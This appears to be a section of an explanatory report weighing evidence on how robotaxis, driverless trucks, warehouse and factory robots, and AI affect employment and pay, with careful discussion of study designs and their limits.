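Data from outside the companies offer some support for growth in total rideshare trips. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts to follow established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. The 268 customers who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025 took 11 percent more rideshare trips in total in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent, close to the 13.2 percent fall among 9,493 customers who never used Waymo.

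The 11 percent growth includes Waymo rides, so it is less reassuring for drivers than it sounds. Waymo customers took about 16 Uber trips in the later period, down from 18.6, and all of the growth came from other services. The more useful result is that they did not cut their Uber trips faster than other people did. But people may take up a new service when they start travelling more, in which case their Uber trips might have fallen less, or even risen, without Waymo. The comparison also does not explain why Uber trips fell so much in both groups.

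*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger design. It studied a ride-hailing platform in Asia where customers could request a robotaxi and a regular car at the same time and get whichever was available, so chance largely decided who got a robotaxi. Customers who got one took 23.2 percent more rides a week afterwards than similar customers who didn't. The increase was 10.2 percent for rides where they had requested only a regular car, so the robotaxi seems to have brought work to the platform's human drivers too.

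However, some of those extra rides came from competitors. Customers who used several platforms took more rides with this one where it had robotaxis and fewer where it didn't, so drivers for other companies, or in other parts of the city, may have lost what this platform's drivers gained. The study also measures only how individual customers responded to a new service, which leaves open what happens to drivers once robotaxis provide a large share of all rides.

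The effect on drivers will also depend on which trips the platform gives them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation by Castro, Gao and Martin of Manhattan and the rest of New York City, based on 1.1 million real trips. When the simulated platform sent driverless cars to the most profitable areas, human drivers' earnings fell and some drivers left. This shows how a platform could harm its drivers, but it is not evidence that any platform has done so.

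### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

The clearest estimate of harm comes from Wuhan, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis. Yu and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income and estimated that the robotaxis reduced average daily income by 10.9 percent in the short run. Drivers in their survey also reported longer hours, more stress and greater interest in finding other work.

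An effect of 10.9 percent is surprisingly large for such a small service. According to China Policy, Apollo Go was handling about 3,900 orders a day in Wuhan at one stage. China Policy also cites a projection of 16,800 a day, or 4.3 percent, by the end of 2024. If that percentage is a share of the city's ride market, 3,900 orders would be about 1 percent. Robotaxis could still have done disproportionate damage by charging very low fares or by working the same districts as the taxis in the study.

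Chinese taxi drivers also faced far more competition from other human drivers. The number of registered ride-hailing drivers in China rose from 4.4 million to 7 million in two years, according to Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers*. One Wuhan driver told Reuters that he had started driving because construction work had slowed. The study's design should remove the effect of these new drivers if they competed equally with all the taxis it compared, but not if they were concentrated in the districts robotaxis served. The Wuhan result is good evidence that robotaxis can reduce taxi drivers' income, though the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

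The evidence from Wuhan does not contradict the findings of Shen and colleagues, because they studied a platform that offered robotaxis itself, whereas Wuhan's taxi drivers had to compete with robotaxis offered by a platform they did not work for.

Something similar happened when Uber arrived. The number of people working in the US taxi industry, including ride-hailing drivers, rose from about 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019, according to a chart in NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*. Yet *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) found that existing taxi drivers lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis. Low-earning taxi drivers also became more likely to leave the trade. A market can therefore grow while people already working in it lose out. But Uber's new trips gave work to a million other drivers, while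 new robotaxi trips give work to far fewer people, mainly cleaners, mechanics and remote staff.

### Truckers who expect to be replaced

Driverless trucks are still too rare to have replaced many drivers, but the prospect of them may already be affecting truckers. Salman (2025) found that employment in truck driving and the number of people getting commercial licences fell more in areas more exposed to driverless vehicles. The remaining drivers there worked longer hours and took part less in the mortgage market than drivers in less exposed areas nearby. Changes in household spending on alcohol and tobacco also suggested greater anxiety.

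Salman's explanation is that people avoid a trade they expect machines to take over. This is not displacement in the usual sense, because no machine has done the work. The resulting shortage of drivers could raise truckers' pay for a while. The main doubt is whether the exposed areas differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on long-haul freight, which had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to automation.

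### What factory robots did to jobs

Economists have studied industrial robots, mostly arms bolted to a factory floor, for much longer. The best-known study is *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compares 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. There were no good records of where each robot was, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

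exposure = Σ (industry's share of local workers × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If 20 percent of a town's workers made cars, and the car industry added 5 robots per thousand workers while other industries added none, the town's exposure would be 0.2 × 5 = 1 robot per thousand workers.

A struggling American industry might buy robots because it was already losing sales to imports. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the number of robots the same industries had added in several European countries, which reflects technological progress more than troubles in the United States. They also checked that the most exposed areas had not been doing worse than others before 1990. The Gridwise comparison includes neither step.

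"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007, so the total loss was around 400,000 jobs. This was serious for places that depended on car plants but small for the country as a whole.

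*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Greater use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. There was no clear fall in total employment, but low-skilled people did a smaller share of the work.

Later studies show that the answer depends on whom researchers compare. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots reduced factory employment in Germany but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Most existing factory workers kept a job with the same employer, sometimes doing different tasks, while fewer young people started in factories. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots later employed about 10 percent more people, while competitors without robots shrank.

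The Spanish result does not mean that robots create jobs overall. If a firm with robots wins customers from its rivals and hires 10 people while they lay off 15, a study of that firm alone records a gain of 10 jobs, although the industry has lost 5. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found this pattern in French manufacturing. The same objection applies to Amazon's steady headcount, since any jobs lost to its robots may have been in shops and smaller warehouses.

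The effects extended beyond rich countries. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (2019) found that exposure to industrial robots greatly reduced the employment and wages of Chinese workers, especially the low-skilled.

### From welding arms to mobile robots

On balance, these studies suggest that robots can reduce employment and pay among the workers they compete with, even where a country loses few jobs overall. This is probably true of mobile robots too, but the estimates of jobs lost per robot do not apply to them. At 3.3 jobs per robot, Amazon's million robots would have eliminated 3.3 million jobs, more than twice as many as the company has. A small machine that carries shelves saves much less labour than a line of welding robots in a car plant.

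The effects of job losses could also spread differently for drivers than for factory workers. Car plants dominate some towns, so a fall in factory employment can hurt local shops and restaurants. Ride-hailing drivers are scattered across large cities with many other employers, which should make it easier for them to find other work. But German car makers could keep many of their workers by using robots to sell more cars abroad. Taxi companies don't have that option because they can sell rides only to people in their own city.

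Robotaxis could also spread faster than factory robots did. Each factory robot needs its own installation, but once a robotaxi can drive in one city, the company can send thousands of copies to others if it has the maps, permits and money. Workers might then have less time to adjust than they had in the 1990s. The German finding about young people seems the most likely to apply to these jobs, because warehouses and ride-hailing platforms have such high turnover that they can reduce their human workforce by hiring less.

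### Office and manual jobs since 2022

There is some evidence that office workers have fared worse than manual workers since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as we would expect if AI threatened only cognitive work.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) uses AI models to score each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do as the technology advanced from older machine learning to agents. It links these scores to a monthly US household survey and compares the winter of 2022–23 with the winter of 2024–25. Occupations with higher exposure had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. The declines were larger in occupations that rely on complex reasoning. In manual occupations, employment held steady or rose slightly as exposure increased.

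The result for manual jobs is weak evidence about the effects of robots, because the exposure scores mainly reflect what software can do. A manual job with rising exposure is one with more paperwork or planning that AI could help with. The result may be good news for a warehouse worker whose scheduling gets easier, but it doesn't show how that worker would fare alongside a robot that picks goods.

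The comparison of two winters also can't rule out other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began laying off workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so LLMs can't have caused that part of the rise.

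The most worrying pattern is among younger office workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms, so layoffs at struggling technology companies can't easily explain the result.

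In a March 2026 study, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found a smaller effect. Unemployment had not systematically risen among workers in jobs with high observed exposure, although hiring of young people into those jobs may have slowed. The two findings are compatible if employers mostly respond to AI by not filling entry-level posts, because a graduate who takes a different job isn't counted as unemployed.

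The evidence of losses since 2022 is therefore somewhat stronger for office work than for manual work, at least for people at the start of their careers. This is partly because robotaxis reached most of their cities only in 2025 and 2026. Researchers have also studied LLMs much more, for which exposure scores and nationwide employment data were already available. Nobody has published a similar nationwide study of workers who compete with robotaxis or warehouse robots.

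### Truckers, warehouse workers and stockers

BLS projected employment growth between 2024 and 2034 in several of the physical jobs most exposed to robots. It expected the number of heavy truck drivers to grow by 4 percent, in line with the average for all occupations. It also expected growth for taxi and shuttle drivers, stockers and labourers who move freight by hand.

These projections are weak evidence that the jobs are safe. BLS generally assumes that technology will change occupations gradually, as it has in the past, so its projections would be wrong if driverless trucks spread rapidly. The figures for taxi drivers are especially limited because most ride-hailing drivers are contractors, and surveys of employers' payrolls don't count them. Even a large drop in the number of these drivers would hardly change the payroll data.

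US warehousing and storage companies employed roughly 1.3 million people just before the pandemic and about 1.9 million in 2022, after a surge in online shopping. By 2025 the number had fallen to about 1.8 million. Online sales had grown more slowly after companies built and staffed too many warehouses, which contributed to the decline, and robots may have contributed too. During the earlier rise, rapid growth in demand could have hidden any jobs lost to robots.

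Trucking has had a long slump for reasons that have little to do with AI. Freight rates fell in 2022 as people shifted their spending from goods back to travel and restaurants, and many small carriers closed. About 30,000 people lost their jobs when Yellow, one of the largest trucking companies, shut down in 2023, nearly two years before Aurora's first driverless deliveries.

Immigration policy has also changed the supply of drivers. In September 2025 the US transport department moved to bar most foreign drivers without permanent residence from getting or renewing commercial licences. About 200,000 foreign drivers without permanent residence held these licences at the time. A fall in the number of truckers after that date could easily be mistaken for an effect of automation. Pay would help to distinguish the two causes, because a shortage of drivers should push wages up, while competition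 from driverless trucks should hold them down.

High turnover makes early displacement hard to see in any of these jobs. BLS expected about 237,600 openings for heavy truck drivers each year to 2034, but only about 9,000 of them come from growth. Almost all the rest arise because people retire or move to other work. If driverless trucks removed the need for 20,000 drivers a year, trucking companies could still advertise more than 200,000 jobs and would have little reason to dismiss anyone.
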